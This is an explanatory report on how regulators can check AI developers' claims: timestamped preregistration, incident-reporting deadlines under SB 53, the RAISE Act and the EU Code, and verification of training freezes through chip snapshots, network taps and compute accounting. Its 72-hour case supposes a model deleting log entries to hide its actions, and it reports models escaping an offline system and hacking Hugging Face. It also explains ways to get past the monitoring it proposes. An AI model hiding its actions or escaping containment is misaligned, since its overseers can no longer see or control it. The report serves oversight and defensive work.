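Researchers preregister a study by writing down their methods and predictions before they see the results, so that they can't change either to fit. Readers therefore need to know whether the plan came before the results. In the October 2026 study of errors in AI training data, Gracia anchored each plan in the Bitcoin blockchain, but for three steps the block came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results. The only evidence that those three plans came first is the study's own logs.

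The three steps assessed how serious the errors were, counted copies of them on the web, and tested a language model trained on legal texts. For the steps on a legal dataset, internet standards, retracted papers and language models' answers, the block came before the first results. A delay before the block is normal for OpenTimestamps and isn't evidence of cheating. Gracia could have avoided the problem by waiting for the block before starting each step, or by also getting a token from a timestamp authority.

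Even when the block came first, the interval rule isn't fully satisfied. The block shows that the plan existed by a certain date, but the results include no challenge value to show that they were produced after that date. Gracia's random draws used fixed seeds written in the plans, so someone with a draft plan could have made the draws before sealing it. Panossian's experiment was stronger in this respect, because its assignments depended on a beacon value published after the plan was sealed.

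Some circumstantial evidence suggests that the plan for testing the legal model, one of the three steps with a late block, was written before the results were known. Gracia predicted that the model would prefer erroneous passages at least 5 percentage points more often than the general model it was based on, but it preferred them 1.6 points less often. Someone who wrote the plan after seeing the results would have had little reason to include a wrong prediction, except to appear honest.

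The study also shows that a plan can come first without determining the result. On the legal dataset, a check of the planned search rule confirmed only 24 of 30 cases. Gracia then lengthened the rule without sealing the new version, and a check on a new sample confirmed all 30. The study's main finding for that dataset, that 95.5 per cent of the testable errors remain uncorrected, depends on the changed rule. Gracia discloses this and describes the benefit of preregistration here as "traceability, not bold predictions".

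### Showing that the evaluation governed the deployment

An evaluation can likewise come before a deployment and have no effect on it. The developer might have deployed run R's model on 12 March because it had promised customers in January that it would. Cheriton and Skeen note that the happened-before relation indicates potential causality, not actual causality. Willassen's stricter definition requires the first event to be necessary for the second. The regulator should ask whether a bad evaluation would have stopped, delayed or changed the deployment.

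The developer can make it easier to check whether an evaluation governed a deployment decision by committing to a decision rule before the tests begin. The rule might forbid deployment if the model completes more than two of 20 hacking tasks. The rule's existed-by date should fall before the tests' not-before date, since otherwise the developer could choose the limit after seeing the score. If the model completes five tasks and the developer deploys it anyway, the evaluation didn't govern the decision.

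The regulator should also ask for a signed approval from a manager with the power to refuse. The approval should contain the hashes of the report and of the exact checkpoint that the developer plans to deploy. A timestamp on the signature, as in the sign-then-timestamp mode of RFC 9921, shows that the manager had approved that model by a certain time, but not that the manager understood the report.

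Access records can help show whether a manager's approval was a formality. It probably was if the manager opened a 90-page report at 15:00 and approved it at 15:01, but probably wasn't if the manager opened the report several times over two days and sent the evaluators questions. The developer controls these records too, so it should have them timestamped every day. Even genuine records have gaps, since a manager may read a printed copy or hear the results in a meeting.

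Re-execution tests whether the report is true. The regulator can take the checkpoint named in the deployment record, confirm its hash, and repeat a random sample of the tests. Models often give different answers to the same question, so the scores only have to agree within a margin set in advance. A match is good evidence that the reported results are real and came from the deployed model rather than an earlier version. But an accurate report may have had no influence on the decision.

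The most direct evidence comes from a deployment system that blocks any model without a passing report. The regulator can submit a failing report and see whether the system blocks the model. It should also check who can override the system and how often they have done so, because a block that managers routinely bypass doesn't control which models are deployed.

If the developer delayed a launch or added safeguards the evaluators had recommended after an earlier evaluation went badly, its evaluations probably influence its decisions. If every evaluation has been favourable, its record can't show whether a bad one would have stopped a launch.

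## Checking incident-reporting deadlines and other dates set by law

A deadline for reporting an AI incident usually runs from the moment the developer learned of the incident. The regulator can easily date the report because it arrives on the regulator's own server. Establishing when the developer learned of the incident is much harder, because people can know something for days before they write it down, and a developer that reports late has a reason to claim it found out later than it did.

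### Reporting deadlines in California, New York and the EU

California's governor signed SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, on 29 September 2025 (Governor of California, 2025). The law created a way for companies and the public to report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Counsel Stack reproduces the section that sets the reporting deadlines. New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its amended text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

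The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines for the first report.

| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days | Discovering a critical safety incident |
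| RAISE Act | 72 hours | Determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learning enough facts for a reasonable belief that it has |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | 24 hours | Discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| EU Code | 2 days | Becoming aware of the model's involvement in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
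| EU Code | 5 days | The same, for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| EU Code | 10 days | The same, for a death |
| EU Code | 15 days | The same, for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law |

The 24-hour disclosure goes to the authority appropriate to the danger, such as the police. In the EU, the reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, which may be well after it learns of the incident. If a developer read on Monday about an attack that wrecked a power station and found out on Thursday that the attackers had used its model, the two days would run from Thursday.

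The definition of an incident also affects when the reporting period can start. In New York, the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the 72 hours may start long after the developer noticed the theft. Under the EU Code, the theft can be a reportable breach even if nobody is hurt.

New York amended its RAISE Act before it took effect. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 after agreeing to amend it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The New York State Senate lists a May 2026 bill on minimum safety standards, but its summary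 doesn't mention reporting deadlines. California's deadlines appear unchanged.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the amendment gives companies more time to meet the rules on high-risk AI systems but doesn't suspend or defer existing duties for general-purpose models. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* describes the separate incident-reporting rules for high-risk systems under Article 73, on which the Commission consulted in late 2025.

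Both American states may accept a federal reporting rule in place of their own if it is at least roughly as strict. A regulator should therefore first check which rule the developer has chosen to follow.

### Dating the moment of discovery

No clock records when a person discovers something or has grounds for a reasonable belief. A company's knowledge is even harder to date, because an engineer may know a fact for two days before telling anyone who can report it.

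The wording of a rule affects how long a developer can delay reporting. If the deadline runs from a "determination", the developer can postpone it by choosing when to decide, for example by leaving the decision to a committee that meets only on Fridays. New York's reasonable-belief test limits this tactic because it depends on when the developer learned the facts, even if nobody had yet drawn the conclusion.

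The RAISE Act joins the two tests with "or" and doesn't specify which prevails. The earlier date is more plausible, because the reasonable-belief test would have almost no effect if a developer could always wait for its own determination. California's "discovering" is more ambiguous, since it could refer to learning the facts or to recognising what they mean.

A regulator could receive a complete incident report and still not know whether it was on time. California and New York require their reporting forms to include the date of the incident, but not the date when the developer discovered it. The EU Code requires the incident's start and end dates, or the best approximations, and also omits the date of awareness.

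It would then have to rely on the developer's alerts, tickets and messages. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission considers it essential to keep records continuously because it is concerned that signs of an approaching incident are easily lost or overwritten before the developer becomes aware of it. The EU Code requires signatories to keep their incident documentation for at least five years, but a developer could rewrite a record at any time before an outsider sees it.

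To prevent this, the developer could run a program that sends an outside timestamp authority a combined hash of all new alerts, tickets and messages every five minutes. The batches should be numbered and linked, and the program should send one even when there is nothing new.

Suppose an engineer writes "the model hid this from us" and the message is in a batch timestamped at 16:04 on Monday. The developer knew by then, and if that knowledge was enough to start the reporting period, a report made more than 72 hours later was late.

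The timestamp can't show that the developer didn't know earlier. A message from that morning calling the problem a probable bug is some evidence that it didn't, but someone may have written the message to delay the start of the 72-hour period. To prove it reported on time, the developer needs a not-before date for its knowledge. Often the only firm one is the start of the incident, because nobody can discover an incident before it happens. A report made within 72 hours of that moment is on time whenever anyone noticed the incident.

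Late logging usually leaves a gap between the time on an alert and the time on its batch. If most alerts reach the authority within five minutes and one takes 31 hours, the developer should have to explain the delay. WoSign's backdated certificates stood out in a similar way.

A developer could hide the gap by holding back Monday's alert and giving it Tuesday's date. To catch this, the regulator can require the developer to commit to the raw activity logs that the monitoring software reads. The regulator can then rerun the software on Monday's logs to see which alerts it should have produced.

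Selective logging may leave gaps in the alert numbers, or tickets that refer to alerts missing from the committed record. The regulator can also trigger test alerts at random times and check that each appears in the next batch. Outsiders hold other evidence, such as a customer's complaint or a paging service's record of alerting an engineer.

None of these checks would detect a phone call, and an employee's account may be the only evidence that one took place. SB 53's protection for whistleblowers who disclose serious risks could therefore also help to enforce the law's deadlines.

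### A 72-hour case

Suppose run R used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, above the RAISE Act's threshold of 10²⁶, and the developer uses the model for programming work in New York once the law is in force. Critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

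| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 02:10 | Monitoring software reports that the model's log doesn't match its actions | 0 |
| Monday 09:30 | An engineer opens the alert and records it as a probable bug | 7 h 20 min |
| Monday 16:00 | The engineer finds that the model deleted log entries to hide what it had done, and tells the safety team | 13 h 50 min |
| Tuesday 15:00 | A committee determines that this was a critical safety incident | 36 h 50 min |
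| Thursday 15:40 | The developer sends its report | 85 h 30 min |
| Thursday 16:20 | The regulator's server records the report's arrival | 86 h 10 min |

The verdict depends on which event starts the clock:

| Starting event | Deadline | If sending counts | If receipt counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic alert | Thursday 02:10 | 13 h 30 min late | 14 h 10 min late |
| Engineer opens the alert | Thursday 09:30 | 6 h 10 min late | 6 h 50 min late |
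| Engineer's finding | Thursday 16:00 | 20 min early | 20 min late |
| Committee's determination | Friday 15:00 | 23 h 20 min early | 22 h 40 min early |

The alert is probably too early a starting point for the reporting deadline. It showed only that two records disagreed, and if 95 of the last 100 such alerts came from bugs, it didn't justify a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. If nearly all of them had been genuine, the regulator would have a better case, but it would still have to argue that a company learns a fact when its software detects it, before any employee has looked.

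The reporting period most likely starts with the engineer's finding, because by then someone at the company knew that the model had hidden its actions. The developer could reply that the engineer didn't yet know whether the model was in a test or how serious the risk was. If a colleague settled both questions at 18:00 on Monday, the deadline would move to 18:00 on Thursday and the report would be on time.

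The developer may also argue that it needed until Tuesday to investigate. This is a weak excuse for waiting to report, because the RAISE Act lets developers file an amended report when they learn more.

If the clock started at 16:00, the verdict depends on whether the developer must send its report by the deadline or the regulator must receive it by then. The RAISE Act requires the developer to "report" the incident to the office within 72 hours but doesn't settle this point. The office could settle it in its rules. A large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) that fails to report as required can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

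A one-hour clock error would matter only for this starting event, because the margin for the others is more than six hours. If the server that recorded the engineer's finding was an hour fast, the true time was 15:00, so the deadline was 15:00 on Thursday and the report was already late when the developer sent it. If the server was an hour slow, the deadline was 17:00 and the report arrived on time.

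The error also cancels out if the same clock records both the start of the reporting window and the sending of the report. It distorts the measured time when the developer's clock records the start and the regulator's clock records the end.

An outside timestamp can remove some of the doubt. If the engineer's message to the safety team was in the batch stamped at 16:04, the server's clock can't have been an hour slow, because the message would then not have existed until 17:00. The developer knew by 16:04, so a report received at 16:20 on Thursday was at least 16 minutes late if the deadline ran from the finding and depended on when the report was received. A Bitcoin timestamp would be too imprecise to prove that the report was late.

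Counting in local time can also introduce a one-hour error. New York sets its clocks back on a Sunday in November, so a 72-hour period that starts at 16:00 on the Friday before ends at 15:00 on Monday. A developer that counted three days would think it had until 16:00. Recording every time in UTC avoids the mistake.

In California, the report would come more than 11 days before the deadline, whichever event started the reporting period. Under the EU Code, the developer might not have to report these events unless they caused harm or involved a serious security breach.

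### Notifying the EU about a large training run

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra safety duties. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it will be met, so the two weeks can start before training does.

The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines that developers plan their chip use in advance, so they should estimate the total computation before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two-week period starts then. A developer with a lower estimate must keep monitoring its chip use, in case the total later reaches the threshold.

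Suppose the developer estimated on 20 December that run R would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. It then had to notify the Commission by 3 January, a week before the run began on 10 January. If the run proceeded at a steady rate for 49 days, it passed 10²⁵ operations after about four days, on 14 January. If the developer wrongly counted from that day, it would think it had until 28 January.

A developer that missed the deadline would have little reason to produce a timestamped estimate, and it could have prepared several and shown only the lowest. The regulator should therefore compare the estimate with evidence from outside the company, such as cloud contracts or chip orders. If a contract signed in November was for far more computation than the estimate, the developer would need to explain the difference.

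The regulator can also check when the run passed the threshold. The training transcript gives the model's size and the amount of data it had processed at each checkpoint, so the regulator can calculate the total operations up to that point. If re-running samples of the training confirms the transcript, timestamps on the checkpoints show by when the run had reached each total. This gives the latest date on which the two weeks could have started, but the developer may have known much earlier that the run would pass the threshold.

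The notification must include the estimated computation, to two significant figures, and the method used to estimate it. The Commission didn't ask developers for the date of the estimate. Requesting that date would make late notifications easier to detect.

The deadline was simpler for developers that had already trained such a model, or were training or planning one, when the rules took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission expected them to notify it within two weeks of that date. Its *General FAQ* notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, so a court might read the notification rule differently. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

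### Proving that a model was on the market before August 2025

A general-purpose model that was on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply with the AI Act. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the law as amended in July 2026, gives the same deadline. A developer could therefore gain up to two years by claiming that a newer model was on the market before the cutoff.

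A checkpoint timestamped in July 2025 doesn't prove that the model was on the market by then, because the developer may have kept it on its own servers until 2026. The AI Act defines placing a model on the market as first making it available on the EU market, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. A release only in the United States wouldn't normally count, unless another company built the model into a product and sold that in the EU.

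The evidence depends on how the developer released the model:

- **Downloadable weights:** a public repository's upload record, and preferably a copy that someone in the EU downloaded, hashed and timestamped before the cut-off.
- **Access over the internet:** invoices and usage records held by EU customers, along with dated copies of the model's answers.
- **A chatbot or mobile app:** archived web pages or app-store records showing that people in the EU could use it.
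- **Internal use:** records that the developer relied on the model to provide a service to others. The Commission's guidelines count this as placing it on the market if the model was essential to the service or affected people's rights in the EU.

The regulator also has to confirm that the model on sale today is the one released in 2025. Its hash will probably have changed, because developers keep training their models after release. A different hash doesn't necessarily mean a new model under the Commission's guidelines, which treat everything the developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model. Pre-training is the main stage, which gives a model its general abilities. The developer can use a training transcript to trace today's weights back to the 2025 release.

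A product name proves much less, since a company can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the chatbot's name. If the replacement came from a new pre-training run and first reached the EU market in 2026, it doesn't get the extra time.

### Financial rules on clock accuracy

EU financial law shows how a legislator can regulate the clocks themselves. MiFID II, a 2014 directive on financial markets, required trading venues and their members to synchronise the clocks they use to record trades. A technical standard from 2017, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/574, set the largest permitted difference from UTC:

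| Trading activity | Largest permitted error |
|---|---|
| High-frequency algorithmic trading | 100 microseconds |
| Most other electronic trading | 1 millisecond |
| Trading by voice | 1 second |

Firms also had to document how their clocks traced back to UTC, identify the exact point at which their systems applied a timestamp, and review the arrangement at least once a year. A 2024 reform moved the duty to MiFIR, a related regulation.

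The reporting rules in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code don't set any standard for clock accuracy. The AI Act requires some biometric identification systems to log the start and end time of each use, but that rule doesn't specify how accurate the clock must be.

Financial market regulators need such precision because they may have to put thousands of trades in order within a second. AI reporting deadlines don't require that precision, but the requirement to identify where a system applies its timestamps would be useful. In the 72-hour case, the regulator would then know whether "16:00" was when the engineer made the finding, saved the ticket or sent the message.

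New York could add these requirements without passing another law, because the RAISE Act lets the new office make rules and consider additional reporting requirements. The office could require developers to keep their clocks within a minute of UTC and to state in their reports when they first received the alert, reviewed it and reached their conclusion. A developer that gave a false time would then risk contradicting its own timestamped records.

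## Checking a claimed freeze on training

In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them got onto the internet from a system that should have kept it offline. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, gives the dates of the pause as 20 September to 1 October. The developer of run R claims to have kept a promise of a similar pause for 90 days.

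Outsiders can't be sure when OpenAI's pause began. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's report, which dates the incident to 20 September. OpenAI stopped the affected run before deciding to pause other training. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) places that decision a few hours after a separate disclosure on Friday, 25 September. OpenAI may therefore have stopped one run for 11 days and the rest for about six.

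The restart is also hard to check. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates it to 1 October, but OpenAI's own account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, is dated 23 October, so a regulator that relied on it would have started looking three weeks late.

The pause covered training, evaluation and some inference (running a finished model). It applied only to OpenAI's "most capable models", and outsiders don't know which models those were. An earlier pause was also partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped some of its training after its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, but continued smaller-scale training.

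METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, examined OpenAI's systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to KSL. However, a vulnerability found in October is not evidence of what the chips were doing in September. Nothing suggests that OpenAI broke its pause, but the only public evidence that it kept the pause is its own statements.

### Amodei's proposed waiting period

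Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, opposes a general pause but wants a legal limit on how fast AI may improve itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger new model may help build the next one. Anthropic has promised that, for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

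The start of such a wait is fairly easy to check. A developer in a hurry would want to backdate the end of training, so the rule should count the wait from the outside timestamp on the model's last checkpoint. For run R, a 90-day wait from 28 February would end on 29 May.

Activity during the wait is much harder to check, because the developer may still run the model for other purposes. An engineer can ask it to repair a billing page or design a better training method. The chips do much the same work in both cases, so someone has to see the requests to tell them apart.

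People inside the company may be able to check a claimed freeze better than any device can. Amodei wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators could read a sample of the requests sent to the model and ask researchers what they used it for. They would still miss work on systems nobody told them about.

### Why timestamps can't prove that nothing happened

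A developer that trained nothing during a freeze has no file to timestamp. Suppose run R's developer timestamps a list of all its models on 28 February and an identical list on 30 May. If it trained another model in April and left it off the second list, both timestamps would still be valid. Hourly lists wouldn't help, since the developer could leave the model off all 2,160.

The regulator therefore needs the compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart describe, which tests whether the unexplained chip-hours leave room for a forbidden run.

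Suppose the developer has 100,000 chips and the freeze forbids any run above 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations. At 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about the top speed of an Nvidia H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, such a run takes

9.9 × 10²⁴ / 9.9 × 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁰ chip-seconds ≈ 2.8 million chip-hours

Over 90 days, the 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours, and the forbidden run needs only 1.3 per cent of that time. A developer could therefore account truthfully for 98 per cent of its chips' time and still have broken the freeze.

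### Shavit's snapshots, transcripts and chip register

Shavit (2023) proposes random inspections to close that gap. The proposal has three parts, and anyone cheating has to get past all of them.

In the first part, approved software on the chip takes snapshots of the weights at random moments. In a large run each chip usually holds only a slice of the model, but that is enough to act as a fingerprint of the training. The chip keeps a log of these snapshots for an inspector to collect later.

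The second part takes place at the data centre, where the developer keeps a training transcript for every model it trains. When an inspector finds a snapshot, the developer must produce the transcript that explains it. The two sides then re-run parts of the training to confirm that the transcript leads to the snapshot's weights. If the snapshot came from a forbidden run, the developer must either reveal the run or fail to explain the snapshot.

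The third part is a register of chips. Governments of chip-producing countries would track each chip from the factory. Without the register, a developer could build up a secret stock, report a lower total, and do the forbidden training run on the unreported chips, which inspectors would never see.

Shavit compares the scheme with nuclear inspections, where inspectors also have to distinguish permitted from forbidden uses of the same machines. The comparison is limited because hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use by 2023, many without the security features the scheme needs, and governments may be unable to find them all. Because of these chips and ordinary consumer chips, the scheme can't reliably detect training runs below a certain size.

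The scheme also trusts the chip to record its own activity honestly, which is doubtful if the owner can extract its signing key.

### How many chips an inspector has to check

Inspectors need to check only a small number of chips. Suppose there are the same 100,000 chips and the same limit, each chip records an average of 0.1 snapshots a day at random times, and inspections cover 30 days.

At top speed, the smallest number of chips that could complete the forbidden run in 30 days is

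m = 10¹⁰ chip-seconds / (30 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 3,858

Each of those chips would record three snapshots on average, though some would record none. The chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻³, or about 95 per cent. The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the run is therefore

p = (3,858 / 100,000) × 0.95 ≈ 0.0367

If the regulator inspects n chips, it misses the run with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 90 per cent chance of detection, this must be at most 0.1:

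n = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 0.0367) ≈ 62

That is about 755 inspections a year. Shavit's own table gives 771.

Spreading the run over more chips wouldn't help the developer hide it. Each chip would be less likely to record a snapshot, but the increase in the number of chips would outweigh this. The calculation already assumes the arrangement that is hardest to detect, in which the fewest possible chips work for the whole month.

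The result is more sensitive to other assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Chips to inspect in 30 days |
|---|---|
| None | 62 |
| The chips reach only 40 per cent of top speed | 24 |
| The run uses 8-bit arithmetic, at twice the speed | 125 |
| The regulator wants a 99 per cent chance of detection | 124 |
| The limit is ten times lower | 627 |

Real training runs rarely get near top speed, which makes 62 a conservative estimate. But it is also optimistic, because it depends on the register being complete, the developer being unable to erase snapshots or swap chips before an inspection, and inspectors recognising any forbidden snapshot they find. If 4,000 chips are missing from the register, the developer can finish the run on them in a month with no chance of detection, however many registered chips the regulator inspects.

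Over a 90-day freeze, the developer has more time and so needs fewer chips for the run, about 1,286. The regulator would have to inspect 178 of the 100,000 chips at the end of the freeze for a 90 per cent chance of catching the run, or 356 for 99 per cent. Three monthly rounds of 62 chips would total 186, slightly more than 178, and would catch an early violation sooner.

### Network taps that send hashes without timestamps

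Rival states may not trust logs kept by each other's chips. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes monitoring the cables instead. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

The main device is a network tap, which copies the data passing through a cable. For run R's developer, the design would work like this:

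1. Taps in the data centre hash the traffic between machines and send the hashes to both the developer and the regulator.
2. The developer stores the traffic itself, which contains trade secrets and customers' data.
3. The regulator later picks some of the hashes at random, and the developer has to produce the matching traffic.
4. The developer loads it into an isolated group of computers inside the facility. These re-run the work and release only an answer in an agreed form, such as whether an approved model produced the traffic.

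The hashes carry no timestamps. Each side dates them on receipt by its own clock, as with the network device that Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues described, so neither has to trust a clock that the other built. Omitting the time also makes the tap easier to check. Cankaya wants several simple devices from different suppliers to hash the same traffic and compare the results. Honest devices will produce the same hash, but adding the time would make their outputs differ because their clocks would always differ slightly. A dishonest device could also hide stolen data in the last digits of its timestamps.

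The regulator's clock gives an existed-by date for the traffic, normally accurate to well under a second, but it doesn't give a not-before date. The developer could record a day of ordinary traffic in February and replay it through the tapped cables in April, while its chips trained a model over untapped cables. To make this harder, the regulator could supply fresh random values for the chips to use in their calculations, which Cankaya suggests as a way to strengthen the evidence.

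The regulator should also treat missing hashes as a warning. If a tap normally sends hashes every second and stops for three hours, something has happened to the tap, the cable or the data centre. A cheat who disables the tap therefore has to send false hashes in its place that would pass a later check.

All of this depends on guarding the building. Cankaya assumes that people or cameras continuously watch who enters, what equipment they touch and how the taps are wired, while sensors look for suspicious radio signals and sound. Inspectors would occasionally check a random sample of the other equipment. The design no longer relies on seals or keys inside chips alone, but it needs far more site access than most companies would willingly give a regulator.

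Much of it is also unproven. Cankaya calls the paper a working draft, invites experts to find mistakes, and says its analysis of possible attacks is underdeveloped. The system is intended to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent, but these figures are only targets. Attackers could build a copy of the system and practise on it in secret. A group of chips that exchanges no data over a tapped cable produces no hashes, so the regulator needs other evidence that those chips are idle.

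### Asking developers to disclose how they used their chips

A much cheaper option is a compute-allocation disclosure, in which the developer reports what share of its chips' time went to training, inference and other work. The developer doesn't have to install equipment or reveal its models. The reports could start almost immediately, and the regulator could check for false reports using cloud invoices, electricity records or statements from former employees.

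The weakness is that a forbidden run can be very small compared with everything else a large developer does. Suppose run R's developer publishes these figures for the freeze:

| Use | True share | Published share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 69.6% | 70% |
| Testing models | 19.6% | 20% |
| Small experiments | 9.5% | 10% |
| Forbidden run | 1.3% | Not mentioned |

The published shares add up to 100 per cent, and the developer has rounded each one correctly. The forbidden run fits into the rounding.

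Exact figures would stop this trick, but the regulator would still struggle to check them. It could compare the number of words the developer's models produced for customers with the chip-hours reported for serving those customers. However, the chips' efficiency varies a great deal with the model, the length of the requests and the time of day, and an error of a few percentage points is enough to hide the run.

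The line between training and inference is also unclear. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program scores them, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the weights. Producing the answers is inference, and it can take up most of the computation. A developer could report those hours as inference, which would be technically accurate even though they were part of training.

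Cankaya expects that disclosures of this kind, such as the split between training and inference, will not be enough against secret development, and argues that the regulator needs evidence of individual workloads. That seems right for a freeze between rival states. Disclosures are still useful to a national regulator that can demand documents and question staff under oath, because they cost little and give investigators a starting point.

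### Allowing only inference

A stricter freeze could ban every use of the chips except running approved models. The regulator would then look for any activity that doesn't come from those models, instead of trying to recognise training.

Inference is easier to check than training in several ways. Each request is short and mostly independent of the others, so the regulator can re-run one without reconstructing weeks of earlier work. The weights should also stay the same throughout the freeze. If the developer commits to every approved model before 1 March, each snapshot from a chip should match part of one of those models, and any new weights would be immediately suspicious.

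The regulator could also limit the connections between groups of servers to a speed that is ample for answering customers but very slow for training. An answer of 1,000 word fragments takes up a few kilobytes, while one complete set of updates for a model with 405 billion weights, the size of Llama 3.1, takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Shavit likewise notes that inference needs much less communication between chips than training does.

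Developers can partly get around speed limits by training with less communication, for example by letting groups of chips work separately and combining their results only every few hundred steps. This usually makes training somewhat less efficient, but a developer might accept that if the alternative were to stop for 90 days.

A developer could also prepare for its next training run under an inference-only rule. It could have an approved model write and score millions of answers during the freeze, then train on them from 30 May. This would complete a large part of the work without any training during the freeze. The rule has to specify whether this is allowed.

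The main objection is that the rule forbids too much. Run R's developer promised not to train anything large, but it may need small training runs to fix a security flaw or study the safety of its models. The regulator could set aside a separate group of chips for these. At top speed, 500 chips could do about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 7.7 × 10²⁴ in 8-bit arithmetic. Both are below the limit, so the regulator would not have to examine what those chips did, as long as they were not connected to the others.

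For the remaining 99,500 chips, inference-only checking is the better choice if the regulator can get taps or trustworthy snapshots. Disclosures are a poor substitute, though they may be all a developer will agree to at first.

### What existed by the end of 2026

Some parts of these systems, such as re-running sampled training steps, work, but there is no public record of anyone combining them to check a real freeze. Shavit presented the complete scheme as a high-level design with unsolved problems.

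Cankaya believes that off-the-shelf components would in principle be enough for the MIRI design. The design also includes wiping the chips' memory, which would remove a half-finished run that the developer had hidden there. Amodo Design, an engineering firm, has published a first test of memory wiping, but under conditions far from those of a working data centre whose owner is trying to cheat.

The use of human observers is further along. Amodei points to Anthropic's embedded evaluators and a White House accord that encourages similar arrangements across the industry. An evaluator in the building during OpenAI's September pause could have checked which jobs were running and when each one stopped. This would have been much better evidence than a blog post, though the evaluator would still have depended on the company to show every cluster.

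### A checklist for run R's 90 days

Most of the evidence has to be collected while the freeze is in force. If the regulator first gets involved in June, it can look for signs of a violation in power records, invoices and interviews, but it can't get snapshots that the chips didn't record at the time. The following steps assume that the developer agreed to them in February.

Opening records, complete by midnight UTC at the end of 28 February:

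1. Agree on what the freeze forbids. The limit should apply to all the training that contributes to one model, so that the developer can't divide a large run into ten small ones. Resuming run R from its last checkpoint should count as training.
2. Obtain a list of every chip that the developer owns, rents or can use through another company. Compare it with sales records and visit a random sample of sites.
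3. Have the developer commit to every model and unfinished run it holds, including run R's last checkpoint, and get an outside timestamp for the commitments.

Coverage, from 1 March to 29 May:

4. Send the chips a new challenge value every day and reject late answers. Record the answers and the hashes from any network taps on the regulator's own server.
5. Inspect at least 178 randomly chosen chips over the freeze, or 356 for a 99 per cent chance of catching a forbidden run.
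6. Match each sampled snapshot or piece of traffic to an approved model or a permitted small run, and re-run some of the work.

Gaps, reviewed every week:

7. Add up the chip-hours that no record explains and compare the total with the 2.8 million that a forbidden run needs. Halve that figure to allow for 8-bit arithmetic.
8. Check which chips the gaps affect. Large runs need chips with fast connections to each other, so a gap shared by 2,000 neighbouring chips is more worrying than the same number of hours scattered across the data centre.

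Closing records, from midnight UTC at the end of 29 May:

9. Send a last challenge value and check the list of chips again.
10. Have the developer commit to all its logs and to every model it now holds. Only then use a public random number to choose the last records to audit.
11. Publish a new challenge value for the developer's next large run, to prevent postdating.

A regulator is most likely to be too strict or too lenient at the seventh step. Suppose faults and repairs leave 0.4 per cent of the time unexplained. This amounts to 864,000 chip-hours, which is too little for a forbidden run, even at the faster 8-bit speed. If 1.5 per cent is unexplained, the total is 3.2 million chip-hours, which doesn't prove a violation but means the regulator can't rule one out.

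The second step deserves the most effort because unlisted chips would not appear in any later step. About 1,286 of them, or roughly 160 eight-chip servers, could complete a forbidden run during the freeze. Chip makers' sales records are the best check because the developer doesn't control them.

### Settling disputed anomalies

Even an honest developer will fail some checks. Cankaya points out that a regulator can't tell from a mismatched hash whether the cause was cheating, a software mistake or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit in a chip's memory. If the regulator treats every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if it accepts every excuse, a developer that cheats can blame a malfunction.

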